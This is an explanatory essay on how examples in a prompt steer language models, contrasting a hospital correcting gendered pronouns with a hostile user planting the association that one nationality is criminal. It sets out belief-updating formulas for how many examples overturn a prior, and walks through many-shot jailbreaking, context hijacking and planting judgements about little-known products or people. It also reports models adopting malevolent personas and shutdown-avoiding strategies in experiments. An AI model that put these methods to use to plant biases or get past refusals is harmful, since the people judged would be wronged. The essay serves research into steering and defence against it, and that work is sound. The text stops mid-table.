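# User steering of language models: how the openness that allows correction also allows harmful associations to be planted

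## What it means to steer a model, and why people want to

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A user can change the model's context, which is the text it reads before it answers. The context window, the most text a model can read at once, has grown over time. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a window of a million tokens, the length of several long novels, at the ordinary price per token.

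A chat product divides the context into roles. The system message usually comes from the company that deploys the model and describes the model's job, such as answering questions about a bank's accounts. The user message comes from the person typing, and the assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies. The model receives all of these as one sequence with markers between the parts, and the markers affect its behavior only because of its training.

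That training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both phases leave the model with priors. A prior is how strongly the model favours an answer or behaviour before it reads the context, and much of steering is moving the model away from its priors.

One way to do that is to show the model examples. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task or pattern from its input while its weights stay fixed. Each worked example in the prompt is called a shot. A few-shot prompt contains a handful, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to hundreds. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of such examples. Three film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" bring out a skill the model already has. With a list of one person's past film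 ratings, the model has to infer that person's taste and adjust its predictions to fit, because its weights don't contain the right answer. The paper calls this second use in-context steerability. The term is also used more broadly for how far text given to a model during use, without retraining, can change its answers in an intended direction, whether that text consists of examples, instructions or documents.

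### Style, facts and judgements

A user who asks for shorter sentences changes the style of an answer. Success is easy to measure and matters to hardly anyone outside the conversation. A user who corrects the melting point a model gives for iron changes a factual claim, and the correction can be checked against a source outside the conversation. Improvement is harder to define when a user changes how the model judges people, products or ideas, such as whether a group is trustworthy or a product is dangerous. A value-laden association is the link a model draws between a person, group, product or idea and a judgement of this kind.

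Such an association may not appear when someone asks about it directly. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to explicit questions about social groups with the words they pair in an association test. Some models' pairings were more stereotyped than their explicit answers, and the gap narrowed when the models reasoned before responding. Asking a model only for its opinion of a group could therefore miss an association that still affects its stories or summaries.

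Facts and judgements can also be hard to separate. Respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, rate their agreement with the statement "Immigrants increase crime rates". Read literally, this is a factual claim that criminologists can check, but the survey uses it to record an attitude. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns items like this into descriptions of what a user values, which a well-steered model should then respect.

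### Two users, one method

A hospital that uses a model to draft notices about its staff might find that the drafts keep calling nurses "she". *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in long texts, found that models added "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor where the original gave no gender, though they rarely made mistakes when the original stated the pronouns. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured the same tendency in OLMo 3, a small model whose developer publishes the version from each stage of training. They had it write 9,600 short narratives about workers, specifying occupation and level of education but not gender, and used a classifier to identify the gender the model had given each worker. The odds that the worker was a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times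 as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

These occupational stereotypes persisted through post-training. Each stage also raised the odds of a female character across occupations, and by the end they were about three times those of the pretrained model. Most American nurses are women, so "she" is a reasonable guess about the average nurse, but it is a poor default when writing about a particular one. The hospital user therefore has good reason to steer the model, and does so by pasting a dozen examples into the user message. Each pairs a short note about a nurse with a draft that uses only the nurse's name or "they". The model then continues the pattern.

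A hostile user can paste a dozen examples in the same layout, each with a short note about a person followed by a draft. In every draft, the people of one nationality are criminals. The user wants the model to portray the next person of that nationality as a criminal too.

The two prompts match in length, layout, role and number of examples, and neither contains an instruction that a filter could catch. The examples in both may also be true, since the hostile user may have picked twelve accurate court reports and left out everyone else. In both cases the model infers a pattern from the examples, and each further example strengthens the inference. Researchers have since described this effect with a formula.

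A filter could help by looking for the topic, since nationality and crime are easy to spot when they appear together, but a moderator building a hate-speech detector or a criminologist coding court records would paste in much the same words. The hospital's format could also be used to restore the stereotype, with examples in which every nurse is a woman and every doctor a man. The users differ in the pattern their examples share, how they intend to use it, and who would be harmed if it is false. A model can detect the pattern, but the text mostly doesn't show the intended use or who would be harmed.

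The two cases are not quite parallel. "Nurses are women" is a stereotype about who does a job, and any value judgment in it is implicit, while "these people are criminals" is explicitly value-laden. Success in correcting the first does not show how easily someone could plant the second.

### How precisely a model follows

Suppose the hospital's examples work. The drafts may still overshoot, so that every nurse becomes a man, or something else may shift along with the pronouns, so that the notices turn stiff and legalistic. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, built a framework that keeps these failures apart. They score a text on several attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that every text becomes a point in a space. Call the source text s, the user's goal g and the model's output o. The steering error is the straight-line distance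 between g and o, and it splits into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the part of the error that lies along the line from s to g, divided by the distance from s to g. It captures too much or too little of what the user wanted.
- Orthogonality is the part at right angles to that line, divided by the distance the model actually moved, from s to o. It captures side effects, changes nobody requested.

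Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose 0.1 less than the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.33. Formality changed by 0.2 while the text moved 0.28 overall, so orthogonality is about 0.71. The steering error is 0.22.

Chang and colleagues measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so the results did not depend on a second model's judgment. They drew 64 source texts from news, social media, novels and film or television synopses and set 32 goals for each, making 2,048 requests in total. They spread the goals evenly over the space because requests for "longer and more formal" are much more common in real chat logs than requests for "shorter and more formal". Llama-3.3-70B,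 the best of its family, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects barely shrank. Median orthogonality for Llama-3.3-70B was still 0.718, about as bad as in the small case above.

When a request mentioned only reading difficulty, formality rose along with difficulty as a side effect. Requests for harder and more formal text, which followed this correlation, had an error of 0.404, compared with 0.535 for requests for harder and less formal text. More elaborate prompts did little to reduce side effects. Taking the best of several attempts helped but required more computing. Reinforcement learning on the error itself, tried on an 8-billion-parameter model with only two attributes, cut mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects, measured as orthogonality, rose from 0.147 to 0.160.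 Part of the reason may be that the untrained model had copied the source text in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects.

The study tested changes to style, not to judgements about people. But if attributes as plain as difficulty and formality are this hard to change separately, judgements probably are too, and a user who corrects one assumption about nurses should check what else has changed.

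### What post-training does to steerability

The hospital user is trying to override a prior, and post-training may have made such priors harder to shift. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many of the tasks involve predicting one person's answers from a description of that person and their earlier answers. The study compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12b, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, where examples only bring out an existing skill, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suspect that tuning creates priors too strong for examples to override, or that it trains models too heavily on questions with a single right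 answer.

After tuning, Gemma's accuracy at predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The tuned model was far too confident in its guesses. This makes it harder for a user to correct the model with a few counterexamples, because they have to move a probability that starts close to one.

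Their proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the pretrained model and trains it on prompts that contain a task description and many sample outputs, counting errors only on the outputs. On 15 multiple-choice comparisons from sources it had not seen, the tuned model matched the pretrained model's accuracy in 10, beat it in 3 and fell behind in 2. So the method mostly keeps what instruction tuning would have lost, and adds some ability to follow a description. In a footnote, they ask whether companies can offer very steerable models while keeping their safety constraints.

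Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a strong default from a loss of steerability. A model may suggest meat dishes by default and still switch at once when told the user is vegan. They trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction, and mostly they could no longer identify which answer expressed the opposing view. For Llama-3.1, a little extra training on that recognition task alone raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, and the trained default largely survived. The recognition questions closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may simply be transfer between similar tasks. The training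 was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. Still, the result suggests that a developer could give a model a firm default and leave it open to correction.

Plain instructions can be very effective on newer and larger models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested explicit instructions to favour one of ten values on GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 cases, even when it was power or hedonism, which the models had ranked low. These results may differ from those of Sorensen and colleagues partly because an instruction states the target value, whereas examples leave the model to infer it. The difference in models may explain more of the gap.

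Instructions can fail when they conflict with a model's tendency to act as a capable assistant. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen-2.5-14B to play a student who is weak at maths, and it still solved 91% of a set of school problems. Olmo-3.1-32B solved 19% under the same instruction, so the size of the problem varies a good deal between models. They then computed the model's next-token scores under both the custom system prompt and a default one, and added a multiple of the difference. With a multiple of two, Qwen's accuracy as the weak student dropped to 11%. Its accuracy as a strong student also dropped, from 92.5% to 75.5%, which is another side effect.

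### Steering towards a whole person

Real users have many preferences at once, and a model must identify the ones relevant to the question. Ghate and colleagues tested this in reward models, which score candidate replies during post-training and so influence what a chatbot learns to prefer. They combined 18 sets of values, drawn from real survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 artificial users. With 24 conversations and several variants of each, this gave 165,888 pairs of replies. Six models, including general models acting as judges, had to choose the reply in each pair that the user would prefer.

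With the full profile of some 200 value statements plus the style preferences, the best model chose correctly in just under 75% of cases. Accuracy exceeded 99% with only the relevant facts, but that figure is a ceiling by construction, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from those facts. The 25-point gap still shows how much accuracy drops when a model has to find the relevant statement among many.

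When a user's values pointed to one reply and their style preferences to the other, without any indication of which mattered more, the models favoured the reply that matched the style preferences by about 33 points. The bias persisted when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the length of the value profile does not explain it. This suggests that judgements are harder to steer than tone, which is bad news for the hospital user but somewhat reassuring about the hostile one. However, the models were choosing between two finished replies, which is different from writing a new one under the influence of planted examples.

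### Authorised and unauthorised steering

Researchers have long treated steerability as a virtue. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, described a social group in the prompt and measured how closely the model's answers matched that group's, treating a closer match as better. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used a similar kind of measurement but treated steerability as a weakness. It compared a model's answers under a prompt that favours government power with its answers under one that favours individual rights, and counted a larger gap as greater susceptibility to manipulation. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted a lot in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more in some languages than in others. Ghate and colleagues, who want more steerable models, warn that the same techniques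 could push users towards particular ideological positions.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to get behaviour that the rules disallow. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that people can stop or correct a system, while security requires low unauthorised steerability.

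His experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, each in pretrained, instruction-tuned and "thinking" versions. He tested them on 76 scenarios meant to elicit strategies useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. He added a short ending to each prompt that either encouraged or forbade such strategies, and GPT-5.2 judged the replies. The instruction-tuned 30-billion model showed the behaviour in 81.69% of scenarios with the encouraging ending and 2.82% with the forbidding one. In the pretrained 30-billion model, the gap was only about 35 percentage points. Post-training therefore made these models more responsive to instructions, whereas Sorensen and colleagues found that it made models less responsive to examples of varied judgement. Both findings can be true, which is a reason to distrust any single score for how steerable a model is.

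Hoscilowicz notes that 76 scenarios and an automatic judge are enough to support only large differences, and 79 points is a large one. The scenarios concern what a system does to keep operating, and none tests an association between a group and a judgement. The models also had no way to tell an authorised ending from an unauthorised one, because both came from the same experimenter, in the same place in the prompt.

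Developers try to supply that missing information by giving instructions different ranks of authority. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb, but the rule against abuse is a default, so the model should generally agree to insult a user who asks for it for fun. The scheme separates system messages from user messages and some subjects from others, but the hospital user and the hostile user both write in the user role, so they have the same rank. Only a rule about the subject matter could treat them differently, and Kirk and colleagues have proposed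 limits of roughly this kind for personalised models.

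## How examples in a prompt change a model's answers

The hospital user's prompt contains no rule about pronouns, so the model has to infer one from the drafts. It gets a great deal of practice at this in pretraining, because the next word of a web page is easier to predict once the model has narrowed down whether the page is a court report, a sermon or a joke, and each line narrows it further. Many researchers therefore describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising a probability as evidence comes in. The model starts from its prior, and each example is evidence about which behaviour fits the text. They call the revised probability the model's "belief", in a purely statistical sense.

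*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula, based on this description, for how many examples it takes to change a model's answers.

### The formula, step by step

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the context calls for some target behaviour c, such as answering questions as a narcissist would, or it calls for c′, which covers everything else. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after the model has read the context x:

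p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first bracket is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the examples than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The log of the prior odds is a constant, b, which is negative if the model starts out favouring c′. If b is −6, the odds are about 400 to 1 against the target behaviour.

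The evidence, measured as the log of the likelihood ratio, grows with the number of examples, N. An ideal reasoner would count every matching example equally, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N, but each further example adds less evidence for a language model. Earlier work had found that a model's error in predicting the nth example shrinks roughly as a power of n, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example contribute A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The N contributions add up to approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

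The formula also covers activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal numbers while it runs. To find the direction for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the internal numbers over answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average over answers that don't. If the model represents the persona along a straight line, adding the direction with strength m shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The effect is the same as changing the prior. Altogether:

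log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts this to a probability. Plotted against N^(1−α), the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top. The two behaviours are equally likely where the log-odds are zero, and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

People who type into a chat product can't reach the internal numbers. For them m is zero, and they can only supply evidence.

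### A worked example

With the invented values m = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are b plus the square root of N. A model with a prior of b = −6 crosses over at 36 examples, and one with b = −12 crosses over at 144.

| Examples (N) | Probability of the new behaviour, b = −6 | Probability of the new behaviour, b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 36 | 50% | 0.2% |
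| 64 | 88% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 12% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 196 | almost 100% | 88% |

Doubling the prior quadruples the number of examples needed, because 1/(1−α) is 2. The stronger prior delays the change without preventing it. It also makes small tests misleading. A developer who tried 36 examples on the second model would see almost no change and might conclude that the model was safe from this kind of steering. Activation steering can reduce the number of examples needed. If it added 3 to the log-odds, the first model would cross over at 9 examples instead of 36.

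The number of examples needed depends heavily on α. If α were 0.8, overturning the same two priors would take 7,776 and 248,832 examples. A million-token window holds about 20,000 examples of 50 tokens each, enough to overturn the weaker prior but not the stronger one. If α were above 1, the examples' contributions would add up to a finite total however many there were, so they could never overturn a strong enough prior. Whether examples can overturn every prior is therefore an empirical question.

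### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas. Three came from the dark triad of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona has a dataset of 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. "Yes" fits the persona for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model can't score well by agreeing with everything. The prompts contained up to 128 of these questions with persona-matching answers, followed by a new question.

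The main model was Llama-3.1-8B. For each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, the researchers averaged the probability of a persona-matching answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to the data from most of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 overall and 0.97 for the crossover points alone. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, gave overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97.

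The held-out data came from the same model and persona at other steering strengths, so the test shows that the formula can fill gaps in a curve. Finding the crossover point for a new subject would first require measuring part of that subject's curve. Bigelow and colleagues also chose personas that they expected a model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so their results can't show that examples overcome every prior.

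The researchers also ran two tests beyond these personas. For traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. In the other test, the prompt contained sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped, and the model had to apply the swapped labels to new sentences. The formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

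Most of the tests involve small models. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, which was no more resistant despite its greater size. It took on the personas after only a few examples, and the correlation was again 0.98.

Two other limits matter more for planted associations. The formula handles a choice between one concept and its absence, but a model could portray a nationality as criminal, lazy, generous or any mixture of these. The formula also describes averages over many prompts. Some prompts will work sooner than average, and a hostile user can try several and keep the one that worked. The persona questions are also about how a model would describe itself, which is fairly different from how it would judge other people.

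The formula also assumes a list of similar examples. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy or sad the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot because the sentences varied widely in the amount and direction of evidence they gave. N has no clear meaning when a user pastes in a newspaper article.

### Does training remove a behaviour or lower its prior?

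If post-training only makes b more negative, then enough examples can bring back a behaviour that it suppressed. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this with a related formula. After n examples of one behaviour, the expected probability of the next such example is

[ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior on the behaviour in the examples and ρ₋ is the prior on the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each would give to such an example, and K measures how much the model learns per example. As n grows, the expression approaches P₊. Training that lowers ρ₊ therefore only increases the number of examples needed to produce the behaviour, while training that lowers P₊ also lowers the maximum probability that examples can give it. In this version the log-odds rise linearly with n, so doubling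 the prior would double the number of examples needed instead of quadrupling it.

Arora and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from five artificial random processes. They then trained the models further on one process alone and used examples in the prompt to try to bring back the other four. A modest amount of this extra training changed the priors sharply but left the models' knowledge of the suppressed processes mostly intact. Larger models needed more of it before their priors changed. Training instead on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs damaged the models' knowledge more deeply, including that of the process it was supposed to favour.

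They also compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and three sets of persona questions. The tuned version had a lower prior on the unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples its belief in that behaviour still rose to the maximum. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this effect. The result is good evidence that, in this one model, examples could still bring out the behaviour after ordinary instruction tuning. Other kinds of training may work differently, since the loss of recognition that Dierking and colleagues found after one-sided training looks more like a fall in P₊.

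Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit doesn't prove that models carry out Bayesian inference. On seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, three curves not derived from Bayesian reasoning fitted about as well as the Bayesian one, and all four had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. In the artificial setting, the Bayesian version extrapolated better from the first 5% of a curve, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best.

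Studies of models' internal numbers offer more direct support. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences generated by artificial processes with hidden states. They used the models' internal numbers to estimate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would assign to those states, with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

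### Flipped labels

Researchers tested examples against priors before these formulas existed. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in prompts for tasks such as judging film reviews, so that good reviews were labelled "negative". They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

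Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels. With these labels, the accuracy of the pretrained PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions never fell below the level of guessing. The same tuning made the models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", for which they had no prior to overcome. A later paper, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), showed that training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as answers partly restored their ability to follow flipped labels.

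More recent small models are less rigid than those of 2023, though how much less is in dispute. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight flipped examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 47.4% on film reviews, and from 66.4% to 53.7% on detecting hate speech, the task nearest to a value judgement. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can refine what a model of this size already does but can't reverse the meaning of its labels. By the formula, however, accuracy with two labels should be near 50% at the crossover point, so the test may have stopped halfway through the reversal. Bigelow and colleagues found that models did adopt swapped labels once there were enough examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that all the models it tested, some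 with little more than a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on questions about a given text.

Larger models still seem to make better use of examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, at sizes from 2 to 235 billion parameters. Examples improved accuracy when the image contradicted what the model had learned to expect in training, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. This helps users plant false patterns as much as it helps them correct the model.

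### Association without inference

Some effects of context are much cruder than weighing evidence. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes one called context hijacking. When GPT-2 was asked to complete a sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it answered "Paris", but when a sentence was added in front saying that the tower is not in Chicago, it answered "Chicago". The added sentence is true and gives no reason to doubt Paris, so a model that weighed its meaning wouldn't change its answer.

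A repeat of the test used 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true and a false answer, on GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B. Telling the models not to think of the false answer made them more likely to prefer it, and repeating the instruction up to five times strengthened the effect. Words related to the false answer, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", had the same effect, so the models were doing more than copying a word from the prompt.

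These models are old and small, but newer ones still show traces of the problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent open and closed models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, they answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. This error differs from ignoring a denial earlier in the prompt, though both involve the word "not".

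Merely mentioning a word in the context also makes a model more likely to produce it as the next word. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed this in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even for words chosen at random. The probability of a random word is usually tiny at first, but can rise 10- to 100-fold after the word is mentioned. The effect was stronger for false statements than for true ones. Between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, accounted for most of the effect.

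Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sentences and 26 models. Some of their prompts opened with an opinion based on the World Values Survey, such as a wish not to have immigrants as neighbours, and then asked about something unrelated, such as the importance of family. The opinion became more probable as an answer even though it didn't answer the question. This effect was weaker in larger models, but the effect on answers that were absent from the prompt was stronger. A hostile user might choose similarly value-laden opinions, but the study measured a tendency to repeat a sentence, and a planted association would have to show up in new sentences about the group.

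Examples that all point the same way can also override what a model knows. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small pretrained models eight short descriptions, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. None of the models chose "dog" over "cat" more than 12% of the time. Replacing one of the eight "cat" examples with a counterexample raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0% to 42%. The hostile user's prompt is just as uniform, so one honest court report about an acquittal might undo much of its effect, although Liu's test used animals and models without instruction tuning.

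Liu regards the result as evidence against the Bayesian account, but a Bayesian would also infer from eight identical labels that the answer is always "cat". A second experiment, with labels drawn from five nonsense words, is harder for that account to explain. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that models pick from the labels in the prompt without working out what the task is. A Bayesian could reply that "use one of these words" is itself a task that fits the examples, but an account that can explain any result this way is hard to test.

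Models probably use both inference and copying. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, applied a version of the same formula to Llama-3.1-8B as it read random walks through two networks of words. The model's internal numbers represented the two networks separately, which simple copying of neighbouring words wouldn't produce. But connections that had appeared in the prompt were easier to influence than those that hadn't, which suggests that the model also copied.

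### When the model has no prior

A model may have no information about a newly founded company or a private individual. The formula's b and the crossover point are then both close to zero, so the first example determines which judgement the model favours. With the values from the worked example, one example in the prompt would raise the probability of the planted judgement from 50% to 73%, and four would raise it to 88%.

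Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested a similar prediction with real and invented names. Their susceptibility score measures how much, on average, a sentence of context changes the probabilities of a model's answers. They tested the open model Pythia-6.9b on 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. Answers about invented names were significantly more susceptible than answers about real ones for 73 of the 122 with open-ended questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The gap generally widened as the models grew, presumably because larger models know more about the real names. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) offers similar evidence, using test statements that include fictional cities, drugs and words.

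Du and colleagues also looked at relationships between people. A sentence in which Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort hug should have little effect on whether a model calls them friends, because the model was trained on a lot of text about them. The same sentence should have more effect for Susie and Alia, two unknown women, because the model has almost no other information about them. Among well-known pairs, the model's answers were harder to change for enemies than for friends. Friendship is closer to a value-laden association than an official language is, but these results come from one older model and two ways of wording the question.

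A model can have priors about a name it has never seen. For example, it may have a strong prior against calling any nationality criminal, even an unfamiliar one, because post-training discourages such statements. Its prior against calling an unknown brand of kettle dangerous would be much weaker. If so, harmful associations are easier to plant about new products and little-known people than about ethnic groups, and easier still about invented concepts planted on web pages. The experiments so far cover only facts and friendships, so this remains a prediction.

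## Many examples of bad behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is one of the stronger priors that post-training gives a model. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested whether examples alone could overturn it. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Earlier attacks used only a handful of examples because context windows had little room for more. During 2023, the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, and the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to know what hundreds of examples would do.

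Each prompt contained an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the question the researchers wanted the real model to answer. They generated the conversations with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. The simplest version of the attack needs an API, because chat products such as ChatGPT don't let users write the assistant's earlier replies.

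### Three kinds of test

Anil and colleagues had a model write roughly 10,000 questions that would break the usage policies of large AI companies, covering violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A classifier counted how often the tested model answered instead of refusing. The attack didn't work on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, with 5 examples in the prompt, but it worked consistently with 256. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the share of harmful answers was still rising at that length.

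Another test used yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy, similar to the persona questions Bigelow and colleagues later used. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the malevolent answers. The last test paired harmless questions with insulting replies, and with enough examples Claude 2.0 insulted the user almost every time.

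A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in HarmBench, sometimes by a wide margin.

The discrimination questions come closest to a planted association. One is a request to explain why women are less suited to leadership than men. A jailbroken model writes the argument because someone asked for it, and nobody checked whether the same model would then rate a woman's job application lower. The hostile user in the earlier example wants something like that lower rating, a judgement that appears when the request is neutral.

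### Narrow and diverse examples

An attacker may not have examples of the exact behaviour they want. Anil and colleagues therefore asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after showing it examples on other topics. Examples of discrimination alone had no effect, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. They found the same pattern for most of the other categories they tried.

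This makes sense on a Bayesian reading. If an assistant answers questions about weapons, drugs and hate speech, the simplest explanation is that it answers anything. If it only produces prejudiced remarks, it might just be prejudiced, so the remarks are weak evidence about whether it would help with a fraud.

The hostile user's dozen drafts are all about one nationality. Given this result, such narrow examples probably wouldn't make the model more willing to help with other kinds of harm, but the user doesn't need that, because the next draft is about the same nationality. A developer who tested the model after the twelve drafts by asking for something dangerous would probably see a normal refusal and learn nothing about the planted association.

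### The power law

Counting successful attacks is a blunt measure when nearly all of them fail. Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability, P, that the model gave to a particular harmful reply. The negative logarithm of P is zero when the model is certain to give that reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Its average over many questions followed a simple curve as the number of examples, n, increased:

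−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

E stands for the average. C sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, and α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. K is a floor that the curve approaches. When K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line whose height depends on C and steepness on α. Anil and colleagues therefore call C the intercept and α the exponent. The belief-updating formula also contains an α, but a larger value there means that examples lose their effect sooner, while here it means that the model learns faster from them.

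The same form also fitted harmless tasks, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to block the attack without weakening that learning. Limiting the length of prompts would also reduce performance on harmless tasks. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that models performed significantly better with hundreds or thousands of harmless examples than with a few.

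Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples. Anil and colleagues found that these models had a larger α and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply.

### Why the exponent matters more than the intercept

As an invented example, suppose K is zero and an attack succeeds once −log P falls to 1, when the probability of the bad answer is about 37%. The attack then needs C^(1/α) examples, which is 100 if C = 10 and α = 0.5. Training that doubles C to 20 raises the number to 400, and training that halves α to 0.25 instead raises it to 10,000.

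| Examples (n) | C = 10, α = 0.5 | C = 20, α = 0.5 | C = 10, α = 0.25 |
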